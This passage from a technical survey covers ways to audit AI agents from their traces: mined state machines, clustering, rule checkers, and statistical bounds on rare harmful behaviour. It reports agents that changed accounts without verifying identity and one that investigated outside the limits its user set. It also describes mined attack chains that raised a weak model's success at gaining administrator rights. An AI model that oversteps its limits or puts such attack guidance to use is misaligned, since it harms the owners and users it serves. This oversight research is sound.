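| read → script | 2 | Yes |
| search → script | 2 | Yes |
| script → write | 2 | Yes |
| script → email | 2 | Yes |
| write → email | 2 | Yes |
| read → email | 1 | No |

The finished machine accepts read → search → script → email, a sequence that none of the five runs contains. This generalisation is deliberate, since otherwise the machine could accept only the sequences it was built from. But it means the machine is not a lower bound on what the agent can do. It is not an upper bound either, because it leaves out read → email, which the agent did in run 5. If the agent sent out the whole invoice list instead of the total in that run, the filter has removed the step an auditor would most want to see. In fuzzing statistics, such one-off behaviour is treated as the best evidence of what remains unseen.

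The machine's state also records only the latest step. After "script", the machine is in the same state whether or not the agent looked up an exchange rate first, so an owner can't use it to check a rule such as "look up the rate before converting dollars" if other steps may come in between.

### Why high fitness is easy to get

Cho and colleagues applied the method to twelve public datasets of traces from agents that write code, browse the web, operate computers and phones, or serve customers. Each dataset contains between 184 and 8,337 traces. The resulting machines had 7 to 43 states, few enough for a person to inspect. The number of states depends more on the labels than on the agents, because the merge always produces one state for each symbol plus a start state, and the datasets used 6 to 42 symbols.

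The team tested each machine by replaying traces that were not used to build it. If the machine can follow $k$ of a trace's $T$ steps, the trace's replay fitness is $k/T$. Average fitness was at least 0.997 on every dataset. In the example, run 5 has a fitness of 1/2, because the machine can follow "read" but not "email". If one such run occurred among 1,600 perfect ones, the average would still round to 1.000.

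A machine can also get a high fitness score by being permissive. One comparison method merged everything into a single state, which accepts any sequence, and it also scored 1.000. Coarse symbols have a similar effect. When the team labelled a coding agent's messages only by sender, two symbols remained and fitness was again 1.000. Such a machine can reject little except two messages in a row from the same sender.

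A machine's rejections are therefore more informative. On the datasets tested, the machines with the normal labels rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled traces. They accepted traces with smaller changes more often. When the team deleted one step from a telecom agent's traces, the machine still accepted 39% of them, so an owner can't rely on it to detect a skipped identity check.

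### Predicting failure

Mined machines can also help predict which runs will fail. Cho and colleagues recorded how often each run visited each state, how long its messages were, how many errors occurred there and how improbable its steps were. They trained a classifier on these features and measured it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Replay fitness alone scored 0.5, the same as guessing, while the full set of features scored between 0.70 and 0.94 on nine datasets.

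On eight of the nine, the labels record only whether the agent completed its task, so a run that completed the task but leaked data would count as a success. The exception is ATBench, a set of 1,000 traces labelled safe or unsafe, where the score was 0.89.

The warning signs of failure vary from agent to agent. Failed runs of a coding agent looped back to earlier steps about twice as often as successful ones, but on a set of web-browsing tasks the successful runs looped more. The scores of simple alarms can also be misleading. A two-rule alarm flagged failing runs of the coding agent when they were about a third complete. It scored 0.904 on F1, a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms, but flagging every run would have scored 0.914 because 84% of them failed.

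### One machine for four models

Three of the datasets contain traces from four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini) doing the same customer-service tasks with the same tools. A single machine built from all four models' traces unsurprisingly replayed each model's traces with a fitness of 1.000. In a harder test, where the machine was built from one model's traces and replayed another's, average fitness was 0.96 for the airline tasks, 0.97 for retail and 0.99 for telecom.

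The team takes this as evidence that the harness shapes behaviour more than the model does. But the symbols leave out what the agent writes and which arguments it gives its tools, so two models could behave very differently and still produce the same sequence.

### How many traces are enough?

Cho and colleagues derive a bound on the number of traces needed to find every transition. Suppose that the complete machine has $r$ transitions, and that each appears in a randomly chosen trace with probability at least $p_{\min}$. If the traces are independent, the probability that all $N$ of them miss a particular transition is at most

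$$(1-p_{\min})^N \le e^{-Np_{\min}}.$$

The probability that they miss at least one of the $r$ transitions is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, $re^{-Np_{\min}}$. To keep this below a chosen risk $\delta$, the owner needs

$$N \ge \frac{1}{p_{\min}}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}.$$

One coding agent's state machine has 51 transitions. If each appears in at least 1% of traces and the owner accepts a 5% risk of missing at least one, the formula gives $100 \times \ln(51/0.05) \approx 693$ traces.

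The weak point is $p_{\min}$, which the owner has to assume. The bound doesn't cover steps rarer than $p_{\min}$. A step that occurs in one run out of 10,000 has a 93% chance of being absent from all 693 traces, yet an office agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would take that step about every ten days. Lowering $p_{\min}$ to one in 10,000 raises the number of traces required to about 69,000. In the coding agent's data, rare commands kept adding states to the machine until about 1,200 traces, so some steps were probably rarer than the assumed 1%.

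The proof also does not account for the method's final step, a filter that removes most transitions that appear only once. It guarantees only that each transition appears at least once. The owner would need about 920 traces to be equally sure that every transition appears in at least two of them.

### Letting a language model choose the symbols

Cho and colleagues wrote separate labelling rules for each dataset, whereas *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to label the steps. The paper studies an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. The model read all the agent's commands and their results, proposed categories such as "found an exploitable permission", merged those that meant the same thing, and then labelled every step.

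The team next applied Alergia, an algorithm from 1994 that merges two states if similar steps follow them with similar frequency. It can keep two visits to the same step separate if different steps tend to follow them, which merging by last activity cannot do. Alergia produces a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each transition.

On one machine, the agent discovered that its account could run any command as administrator. The chain shows that it used this power immediately in 30% of cases and kept exploring in the other 70%. Reading a single trace would not have revealed that the delay was typical.

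The chains can also help another agent. A small model with 14 billion parameters gained administrator rights in 1 of 60 attempts on its own. When software followed the chain during the attack and suggested one step at a time, the model succeeded in 23 of 60. Publishing a mined model of a capable agent may therefore make weaker agents more capable.

The study is a proof of concept with 12 machines and 20 runs on each. A behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs has about a one-in-three chance of never appearing in 20 runs. The chain for one machine had 57 states. Each run could last at most 20 turns, so there were on average no more than about seven observations per state, which makes the chain's probabilities rough.

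### Mining conditions as well as order

An agent's steps can be in a normal order while their content is wrong. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) therefore mines two kinds of rule from normal traces. One of its test agents reads a patient's description of symptoms, recommends hospital departments and fetches a checklist from each. TraceAegis first works out a hierarchy of tools from the order of past calls, then uses it to split long traces into short units, such as "record the symptom, then suggest a department". A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurred, for example that knee pain or arm pain led to orthopaedics.

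TraceAegis classifies a new run as abnormal if it contains a previously unseen unit or if the conditions don't fit. It would flag an agent that sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even if the order of the calls was familiar. It needs only the tool calls and results that pass through a gateway, so an auditor can use it without seeing the agent's prompt.

The team created 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for the clinic agent, and as many of each for an agent that files purchase requests. On the clinic traces, TraceAegis with its best model found 96.3% of the abnormal runs, and 96.7% of its alarms were correct. The same model without TraceAegis found 77.7% of the abnormal runs. In a test at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies, including a run in which the agent wrote its report before verifying the results.

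The share of alarms that are correct would be much lower in ordinary use. Judging by the scores, half the traces in the clinic test were abnormal, and TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 of 300 normal ones. If one of an agent's 1,000 daily requests was abnormal, the same error rate would produce about 33 false alarms a day.

### What failures add

*Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) uses examples of failure, which Gold's learner lacks. It mines rules in temporal logic, where $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually" and $\mathbf{G}$ means "always". The rules must hold in every successful trace and fail in every unsuccessful one.

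The main example is a game in which a player must cross a frozen lake to a goal while avoiding three holes. From two successful and two failed games, the method correctly mined $\mathbf{F}(\text{player at goal})$. It also mined $\mathbf{G}\neg(\text{move up})$, or "never move up", which is nonsense as a rule but separated the successful games from the failed ones. A player that followed this rule walked straight down into a hole.

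With that failure added to the examples, the method found a better rule:

$$\mathbf{G}\neg(\text{player at hole 0} \lor \text{player at hole 1}).$$

The third hole was missing because no game had yet ended there. The method mined the complete rule only after the next player fell into that hole. Because the rule compares the player's position with the positions of the holes, it also works on boards with different layouts. In the team's tests, players built from such mined rules won every game on new layouts, after at most 20 examples.

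Falling into a hole in a game does no harm. A failure by an office agent would be an actual leak or a deleted archive, unless the owner can produce it safely in a sandbox. Fuzzing is one way to produce such failures, and each confirmed fault gives the miner a negative example. These traces are still not quite what Gold's second result requires, because they are labelled as unwanted, not impossible. The agent has just shown that it can produce them.

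### Rules that come from instructions

Some tools that work on traces take their rules from elsewhere. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's prompt and tool descriptions. The model is instructed to extract only rules that the text states explicitly. Other model calls then judge whether a trace complies with those rules. AgentPex therefore describes part of the declared envelope and compares the agent's behaviour with it.

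Sharma and colleagues examined 424 customer-service traces from three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score for the outcome in 58 traces, but it broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83%). Many of the breaches were minor. The most common was to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, which the prompt forbids. Others were more serious. In seven instances, o4-mini changed an account without first verifying the customer's identity. The team checked 13 reported breaches by hand and found no false alarms, but the sample was small.

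AgentLTL, from Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, leaves the writing of rules to the developer. A rule such as

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{search} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{cite})$$

requires the agent to follow every search with a citation at some later point. An ordinary program checks the rules, so the same trace always gets the same verdict. It can also check a run in progress and block a call that would break a rule, but only for rules that a partial trace can settle. Before the run ends, nobody can say that the agent will never cite its source. "Verify identity before changing the account" is easier to enforce, because the forbidden call itself is the violation.

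In one test, AgentLTL blocked such calls with a warning but let them through if the agent repeated them unchanged. Compliance improved for five of seven models. A setting like this steers an agent but doesn't limit what it can do.

Getting the rules right is harder than checking them. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8–34.2% of the time. Mining looks attractive by comparison because the traces already exist and nobody has to write the rules down.

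### What happened, what is allowed and what is possible

The saving comes at a price, because a mined rule has no authority behind it. What a broken rule means depends on where the rule came from:

| Source of the rule | Meaning of a run that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Past traces | The agent did something new, which may be harmless |
| The owner's instructions | The agent left its declared envelope |
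| A barrier that the agent cannot bypass | The supposed upper bound was wrong |

In 128 of 140 traces, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke its instructions by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. A miner with symbols fine enough to record this would learn it as normal behaviour, and might raise an alarm when the agent followed its instructions. Ammons and colleagues could assume that most programs used a library correctly, because many programmers had written and debugged them independently. But one agent's traces all come from the same model and prompt, so the same mistake can appear in nearly all of them. If an attacker's instructions were already in the agent's memory when the owner collected the traces, the miner would learn the attack as normal behaviour too.

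A mined rule also does not restrict the agent. In all five of its runs, the office agent read a file before sending the email, and the email came last. The harness enforces neither pattern. A user could probably break the second one in a single run by asking the agent to email Dana first and then tidy up the invoice folder.

Mined rules are more useful as questions for the owner. If every email in the traces went to a single colleague, the owner can ask whether that should always be so. If it should, the owner can have the harness block email to anyone else, which makes the pattern an upper bound on what the agent can send. If nobody knows whether the agent would ever break the pattern, a fuzzer can try to make it, with the mined rule as the test oracle.

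## What does clustering of traces reveal?

Clustering sorts traces, or single steps from them, into groups of similar items. An owner with thousands of traces can then read a few examples from each group, instead of every trace, to learn what kinds of things the agent has been doing. The owner may want to know this before looking at mined rules and state machines, which describe the order of the agent's steps.

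### From traces to groups

Most methods follow the same five steps:

1. Describe each run or step. The description can be a set of measurements, such as the number of tool calls and the share that failed, or a short summary by a language model.
2. Turn the description into a vector, which is a list of numbers. For text, an embedding model does this, and texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that lie close together.
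3. Group the vectors that lie close together.
4. Label the groups. A language model usually reads a few examples from each group and writes a name.
5. Check the groups. People read some of the traces and decide whether each name fits.

The most common grouping method is k-means, in which the user chooses the number of groups, $k$. The algorithm starts with $k$ centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. It tries to make this total small:

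$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2,$$

where $C_j$ is the $j$th group and $\mu_j$ its centre.

This total is weighted towards common behaviour. Suppose 500 runs of the office agent form a loose group with an average squared distance of 1 from the centre, so their total is 500, and splitting the group in two would reduce it by a third, or 167. A single odd run adds roughly the square of its distance from the nearest centre. Giving that run its own group therefore reduces the total more than the split does only if the run is at least 13 units away, about 13 times the typical distance within the group.

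Anthropic's Clio (2024) made this procedure well known as a way to study AI use. A model summarised conversations with the chatbot Claude, k-means grouped the summaries, and a model named the groups and arranged them in a hierarchy. The aim was to let staff see how people used Claude without reading private conversations. Clio dropped groups with too few users or conversations because a rare topic might identify somebody, but this also removed the rare behaviour that a safety auditor would want to see.

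*TraceDance* (2026) applies a similar procedure to 20,000 sessions with the agents Claude Code and OpenClaw. A model wrote one phrase for each session's subject and another for its type of task, and k-means sorted each set of phrases into 20 groups. These groups show what people asked for, which may differ from what the agents did. When the harness compressed a long session's history, the phrases covered only the part before the first compression.

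### Clustering single steps

If an agent sends one odd email among nine ordinary steps, the summary of the whole run may hardly change. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) presents a system that clusters individual steps instead of whole runs and is designed to handle millions of steps. To save money, it computes an embedding for every step but has a language model read only samples.

Taxi can assign a step to the group with the nearest centre or to a group whose text pattern the step matches, such as a certain error message. In an experimental third method, a small model picks the written definition that fits the step or answers "none of these". A coding agent can build the groups and check them as it goes. It reads steps from the centre and the edge of each group, splits groups that mix different activities, and merges near-duplicates. A simpler mode skips these checks. Dar does not report how often steps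 end up in the right group.

The main demonstration used four agents with the same harness, and each had to decide whether warnings from a code scanner pointed to real vulnerabilities. The 2,737 warnings produced 10,515 runs and 87,140 steps. Dar grouped the runs by the subject of their final step. On two subjects, including network security, all four agents were right only about a quarter of the time, but they were almost always right about third-party code. Dar checked that a few batches of code did not cause this gap. Leaving out each subject's three largest batches changed its accuracy by at most two percentage points.

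Dar also describes five cases from real use. In one, a group of steps showed that, across many runs, an agent was investigating things outside the limits the user had set. The agent still completed its tasks, so a success rate would not have revealed the problem. These cases are anecdotes and don't show how many such problems Taxi missed.

### Testing a pattern against the traces

A group of similar traces suggests a pattern but doesn't show how widely it holds. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, first released in May 2026, separate the two tasks. Their system uses language-model agents in three roles:

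1. Scouts read a sample, typically 50–200 traces, and propose patterns with examples.
2. An orchestrator chooses which patterns to test.
3. An investigator takes one pattern, looks for it across the traces, and compares groups such as successful and failed runs. It marks the pattern as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.

The report includes only confirmed patterns, each with a count and supporting traces. In one example, agents answered expert-level exam questions. Of the 112 wrong answers for which the agent had used Python, 94 came from code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model.

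A count like this is easier to check than a group's name because a reader can open the cited traces. The paper describes a search of every trace, but the investigator's instructions also allow "a large representative subset". The scouts' sample is part of the collection used for the test, so the same traces can suggest a pattern and help confirm it. New traces would provide a stronger test.

The reports seem useful to developers. Twelve software engineers each had 90 minutes to improve a spreadsheet-editing agent that initially passed 27.0% of its test tasks. The average rose to 57.4% for the six given the system's report and to 43.2% for the six given one from a simpler set of agents. On a harder benchmark, with eight engineers in each group, the averages were 20.5% and 18.4%, compared with 19.4% for the unmodified agent. Everyone in a group received the same report, so the study compares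 individual reports more than the systems that wrote them.

Scouts can miss rare behaviour at the first stage. If one trace in 1,000 shows a behaviour, a scout that samples 200 at random has only an 18% chance of including it. The orchestrator is told not to drop a pattern for appearing in few traces, but that helps only after a scout has found the pattern.

*Gym-Anything* (2026) uses a fixed list of 15 patterns instead. A model summarised 2,981 runs by agents that operate ordinary software, and a model then checked each summary for these patterns. In 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, the agent abandoned the program's graphical interface for a command line or another tool. This method can find several patterns in one run, which ordinary clustering doesn't allow, but it cannot find patterns that aren't on the list.

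### Stable differences between models

Researchers can also group the measurements themselves to see which habits tend to occur together. For *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 traces from 21 benchmarks. They removed unsuitable traces, limited how many came from each combination of model, task and harness, and analysed the remaining 27,803, which covered 80 models and 50 harnesses.

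The team calculated 318 features of how the agents acted and wrote, such as how often planning followed an action. For each feature, they fitted the model

$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{harness}} + \gamma_{\text{model}} + e_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the feature's value in run $i$, $\mu$ is a baseline, the next three terms are the effects of the task, harness and model, and $e_i$ is what remains. They subtracted the estimated effects of task and harness, then kept features that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. Of the 318 features, 79 passed.

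Factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain why features vary together, reduced the 79 features to six traits. One is planfulness, or how regularly an agent states what it will do next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful models, and GPT-5.1 and o3 were among the least.

The differences are stable on average but don't predict a single run well. For the 31 action features that passed, the choice of model accounted for 11–36% of the variation left after the adjustment, and the rest was between runs of the same model.

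The labels are another weakness. A language model assigned the types of action, and its agreement with a person on 56 steps was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model found planning in 22 steps and the person in 11. A consistent labeller can still detect real differences between the models being studied, but what it labels as planning may be partly a style of writing.

### Possible steps and frequent steps

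These results can be consistent with the single state machine that fitted traces from four models, because the two measure different things. The machine's fitness score depends only on whether it allows each step, while the traits depend largely on how often agents do things.

Suppose two models run the office agent. After reading a file, the first searches the web in 90% of runs and runs a script in 10%, while the second does the reverse. A machine built from either model's traces would contain both transitions and could replay every step in the other's, so fitness would be perfect even though the models take these steps at very different rates.

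In Dar's experiment, the same eight types of behaviour described all four agents, but the agents differed in how often one type followed another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 often consulted a tool for vulnerability patterns just before deciding, which the two Gemini models rarely did.

The possible envelope depends on whether a step can happen at all, and neither result settles that. A step missing from the shared machine may only be rare, and a model's average habits are weak evidence about its rarest actions. The differences between models matter a great deal for estimating how often something will happen, so an owner who changes the model cannot assume that the old rates still hold.

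### Does the model or the harness matter more?

Neither result shows whether the model or the harness has more influence, because the four models had the same tools and tasks, and Zhao and colleagues removed the effect of the harness before comparing models.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, address the question with 64,380 runs of agents that fix software bugs. The runs cover 126 configurations, each pairing a model with one of 43 harnesses. Three models each ran in six to eight harnesses, so the team could compare harnesses with the model held fixed. They could also compare models, since 33 ran in the same harness.

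With the model fixed, the harness explained between 17% and 90% of the variation in what agents did, depending on the feature and model. Among runs of a similar shape, the harness mattered more than the model in 44 of 63 comparisons, but for long, exploratory runs the model mattered more in 12 of 18. The harness here includes the prompt and tools, so the results don't show which part of the harness was responsible.

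In the paper, the harness explains 64% of the variation between configurations in how run length relates to success, and the model family explains 10%. These figures don't describe variation in run length itself. The comparison favours the harness, because 43 harness labels can fit chance patterns more easily than six model families can. Randomly shuffled harness labels still explained 33% on average across the features tested. The harness effect on the link between length and success is well above chance, but the gap between 64% and 10% probably exaggerates its advantage over model family.

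The task can also matter more than the model. Dar scored pairs of runs on how similar their mixes of behaviours were. Runs by different models on the same warning scored 0.58, runs by the same model on different warnings scored 0.29, and unrelated runs scored 0.23.

An owner should therefore treat each combination of model and harness as a separate agent and test it on the tasks it will perform. Agents can differ both in how often a behaviour occurs and in whether it is associated with success. Runs with fewer errors were more likely to succeed in 47 of Ma and colleagues' configurations, but less likely to succeed in 48 others. A group labelled "many errors" could therefore contain an agent's worst runs or the runs in which it was most persistent in making repairs.

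### Choices that change the groups

Different descriptions of the same steps can produce different groups. Dar grouped the 87,140 steps in two ways. Text patterns produced 29 groups, based mainly on what the agent was doing, such as tracing data or recovering from an error. Embeddings, applied separately to the steps for each tool, produced 36 groups based on what the code was about, such as database queries. Both groupings are reasonable, but an auditor looking for a particular action could easily miss it in groups based on subject.

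Averaging removes even more detail. Ma and colleagues described each configuration by 16 features, mostly summaries over about 500 runs, before sorting the configurations into types. Such summaries give a stable picture of typical behaviour, but a single dangerous run would have almost no effect on them.

The number of groups is also a choice. One guide is the silhouette score. For an item whose average distance is $a$ to the others in its group and $b$ to those in the nearest other group, the score is

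$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and a higher average means clearer separation. Ma and colleagues got 0.40 with four groups, 0.32 with five and 0.29 with six. They chose five because four merged two types that they wanted to advise developers about separately. Six would have split off a group of only three unusual configurations. Their choice was sensible for giving advice, but an auditor might have wanted to see those three.

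Some algorithms don't need the number of clusters in advance and leave isolated items ungrouped. *Divergent Paths* (2026) uses one of these, HDBSCAN, and puts all the ungrouped steps into a single outlier state. This separates unusual steps from ordinary ones, but it would treat an unexpected email and an unexpected deletion as the same behaviour.

### Three runs treated as negligible

A small example from April 2026 shows how rare behaviour can disappear even when the algorithm has found it. In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that controls access to protected resources. Its prompt was: "Users are generally allowed. Reject users that are unauthorized and untrusted." The second sentence could mean users with both faults or users with either. The team asked 100 times whether Trudy, who was authorised but untrusted, should have access, and the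 expected answer was no.

The 98 valid runs fell into five groups:

| Label | Runs |
|---|---|
| "Allow unless both unauthorized and untrusted" | 58 |
| "Apology and refusal" | 37 |
| Three groups with one run each | 3 |

The team treated the three single runs "as negligible" and did not report what the agent did in them. This was reasonable because they wanted to repair the ambiguous prompt, and the split between 58 and 37 runs showed the ambiguity clearly.

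Those three runs are the first ones to read for someone who wants to know what the agent can do. They may contain only odd wording, or they may contain an action that nobody expected from an access-control agent. With three singletons in 98 runs, the missing-mass estimate is that about 3% of further runs would also show something new. With only two groups, k-means could not have separated the three runs without merging the large groups. It did separate them here, but people discarded the result.

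The large groups need checking too, because a language model named each one from a sample of three traces. If three of the 58 runs in the largest group had done something different, a random sample of three would have missed them all 85% of the time. That group's label also only restates a rule, so readers can't tell from it whether the agent let Trudy in.

### What an owner can do with the groups

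Clustering helps people notice what the traces contain, especially recurring problems that nobody thought to look for. It guarantees nothing about behaviour outside the traces, so it cannot set an upper bound on what the agent can do. It also doesn't raise the lower bound, because the individual traces already prove that the agent can do what they record.

The groups can also serve as the behaviour classes for a missing-mass estimate. But if every new run goes to the nearest centre, as in Taxi's embedding groups, a new behaviour gets an old label and is never counted as new. An owner can avoid this by forming the groups from one batch of traces and setting a maximum distance from each centre. Any run in a second batch that is beyond that distance from every centre counts as new, and the owner compares these runs with one another to find the singletons.

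A person can easily inspect the small groups, such as a dozen singletons. But a harmful run can end up in a large group if the descriptions leave out a detail such as the recipient of an email. An exact search is better when the owner already knows what to look for. For example, a list of every address the agent has emailed would reveal a message to a competitor.

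## What do clean test runs prove about rare behaviour?

An owner may care more about one harmful act, such as emailing the invoice list to an outsider, than about the variety of an agent's behaviour. If the office agent never does this in many test runs, the owner can't conclude that it is unable to, but can estimate a likely upper limit on how often it would do so under the same conditions.

### The rule of three

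Let $p$ be the probability that a run includes the harmful act, and suppose that the runs are independent and that their requests come from the same source as those in real use. Each run is clean with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ runs are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

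The first approximation holds because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and the second because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

With 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the rate of harmful runs is about 1%. If a company runs the agent 100,000 times a day, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 harmful runs daily. The true number may be zero, but 300 runs are too few to tell.

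| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful runs a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

Doing 300,000 test runs with five tool calls each would take about 17 days at the speed of ChainFuzzer's experiment. Even if all of them were clean, the agent could still have one harmful run a day.

After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3%. This is far tighter than the 16-percentage-point margin for the probability of any unseen behaviour class, but it applies only to the one behaviour that the owner named in advance.

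*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to eight sets of harmful requests used to test language models. If a model gives a harmful answer to one such request in 1,000, it has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 requests in the StrongREJECT set. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean answers, but the largest set has only 2,100 requests. Seven of the eight are large enough to rule out a rate of 1%. These are rates per harmful request, so they don't show how often the model would do harm in ordinary use.

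Like the missing-mass estimate, the bound covers only what the test oracle can detect. If a judge model catches a share $s$ of harmful runs, $n$ clean runs bound $sp$ instead of $p$, so the bound on $p$ becomes $3/(sn)$. If the judge catches half of them, 300 clean runs are consistent with a harmful-run rate of up to 2%.

### Why testing alone can't show very low rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before AI agents existed. Regulators wanted critical equipment in civil aircraft to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and manufacturers were starting to build that equipment around complex software. Two papers from 1993 argued that nobody could show by testing that software met such a requirement.

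In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testing one copy until it fails would take about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take about 114 years.

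They then examined two possible shortcuts. The first was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of bug removal. If that trend continued, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

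The other shortcut is redundancy. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two versions fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in ten billion hours. But if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, the system is hundreds of times less reliable than calculated, and a 100-year test would probably not reveal the problem. Failures often aren't independent. When researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

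The same mistake is easy to make with agents. An owner might have a second model check every email the first one writes, and multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both fail. That estimate is correct only if the two models' errors are unrelated, and whatever leads the first model to make an error may well lead the second to miss it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. The rule of three doesn't give the probability that a particular agent is safe. Its 95% means that an agent with a rate above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of producing a clean record. To say how likely the agent is to be safe, we need a prior, which is a statement of what we believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer who starts with no knowledge and sees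 a system run for time $t_0$ without failure should give it this probability of lasting a further time $t$:

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

The observer should therefore expect even odds that the system will run without failure for as long again as it already has. By the same reasoning, after 300 clean runs, the chance that the next 100,000 will all be clean is about 0.3%.

An observer with strong prior beliefs can conclude more, but those beliefs need evidence too. A good record with earlier products helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12. Even that estimate assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and no accepted measure of similarity between software products existed.

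Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed the argument 18 years later and found its message still valid. They wrote that the limit on what tests can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and is not the fixed number some readers thought they had set. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. With so many runs, statistical error matters less than whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy.

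An owner can avoid depending on the agent having a very low failure rate. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s did not allow claims of a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate mechanisms. Similarly, if an agent's owner has the mail server refuse outside addresses, the owner needs evidence about a simple filter instead of a language model.

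### What prior knowledge can add

Conservative Bayesian inference partly answers the 1993 argument. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can justify one, and its details strongly affect the result when failures are rare. The conservative method needs only one or two beliefs and gives the most pessimistic result among all the priors that fit them.

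Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. The assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the unknown failure rate $X$ is no higher than a demanding engineering goal $\epsilon$. The claim to be tested is weaker, namely that $X$ is no higher than some larger value $p$. After $n$ miles or runs without failure, the assessor can hold the claim with a confidence of at least

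$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

The formula describes the worst case. If the system met its goal, we assume it only just did, with a rate of exactly $\epsilon$. If it didn't, we assume a rate just above $p$, because that is the unacceptable rate most likely to produce a clean record.

Zhao and colleagues asked how many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers. Their engineering goal was 100 times safer. The last column applies the formula to the office agent, with a goal of 0.01% and a claim of 1%:

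| Confidence before the test that the system meets its goal | Miles for the cars | Clean runs for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 76 |
| 10% | 476 million | 517 |
| Not used (classical method) | 275 million | 299 |

Strong prior confidence reduces the testing by three quarters, but most of the final confidence then comes from the prior rather than the test. An assessor who starts at 90% needs the test only to raise confidence to 95%, while one who starts at 10% needs more testing than the classical method requires.

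Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence in a car on simulations and on safety systems simple enough for engineers to verify by ordinary means, such as one that stops the car. The owner of an agent could make a similar argument about a sandbox or a mail filter. Having 90% confidence in a new language model's own behaviour seems harder to justify, since few models have a long record and each differs from the last.

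The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long the test, because the assessor's beliefs allow the rate to be exactly $\epsilon$. An owner who starts out 90% confident in a rate of at most 0.01% would still have no basis, from those beliefs alone, for claiming 0.001% after a billion clean runs.

### Forecasting from near misses

The methods so far treat all clean runs alike, even though one request may have had a 1% chance of causing harm and another a one-in-a-billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing.

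They call the probability that a given query produces a certain behaviour its elicitation probability. The forecast has four steps:

1. Draw test queries from the same source as real ones, and estimate each query's elicitation probability $q$.
2. Convert each $q$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln q)$, which rises as $q$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of that share.
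4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in use. Convert the score there back into a probability.

The fitted line is

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b,$$

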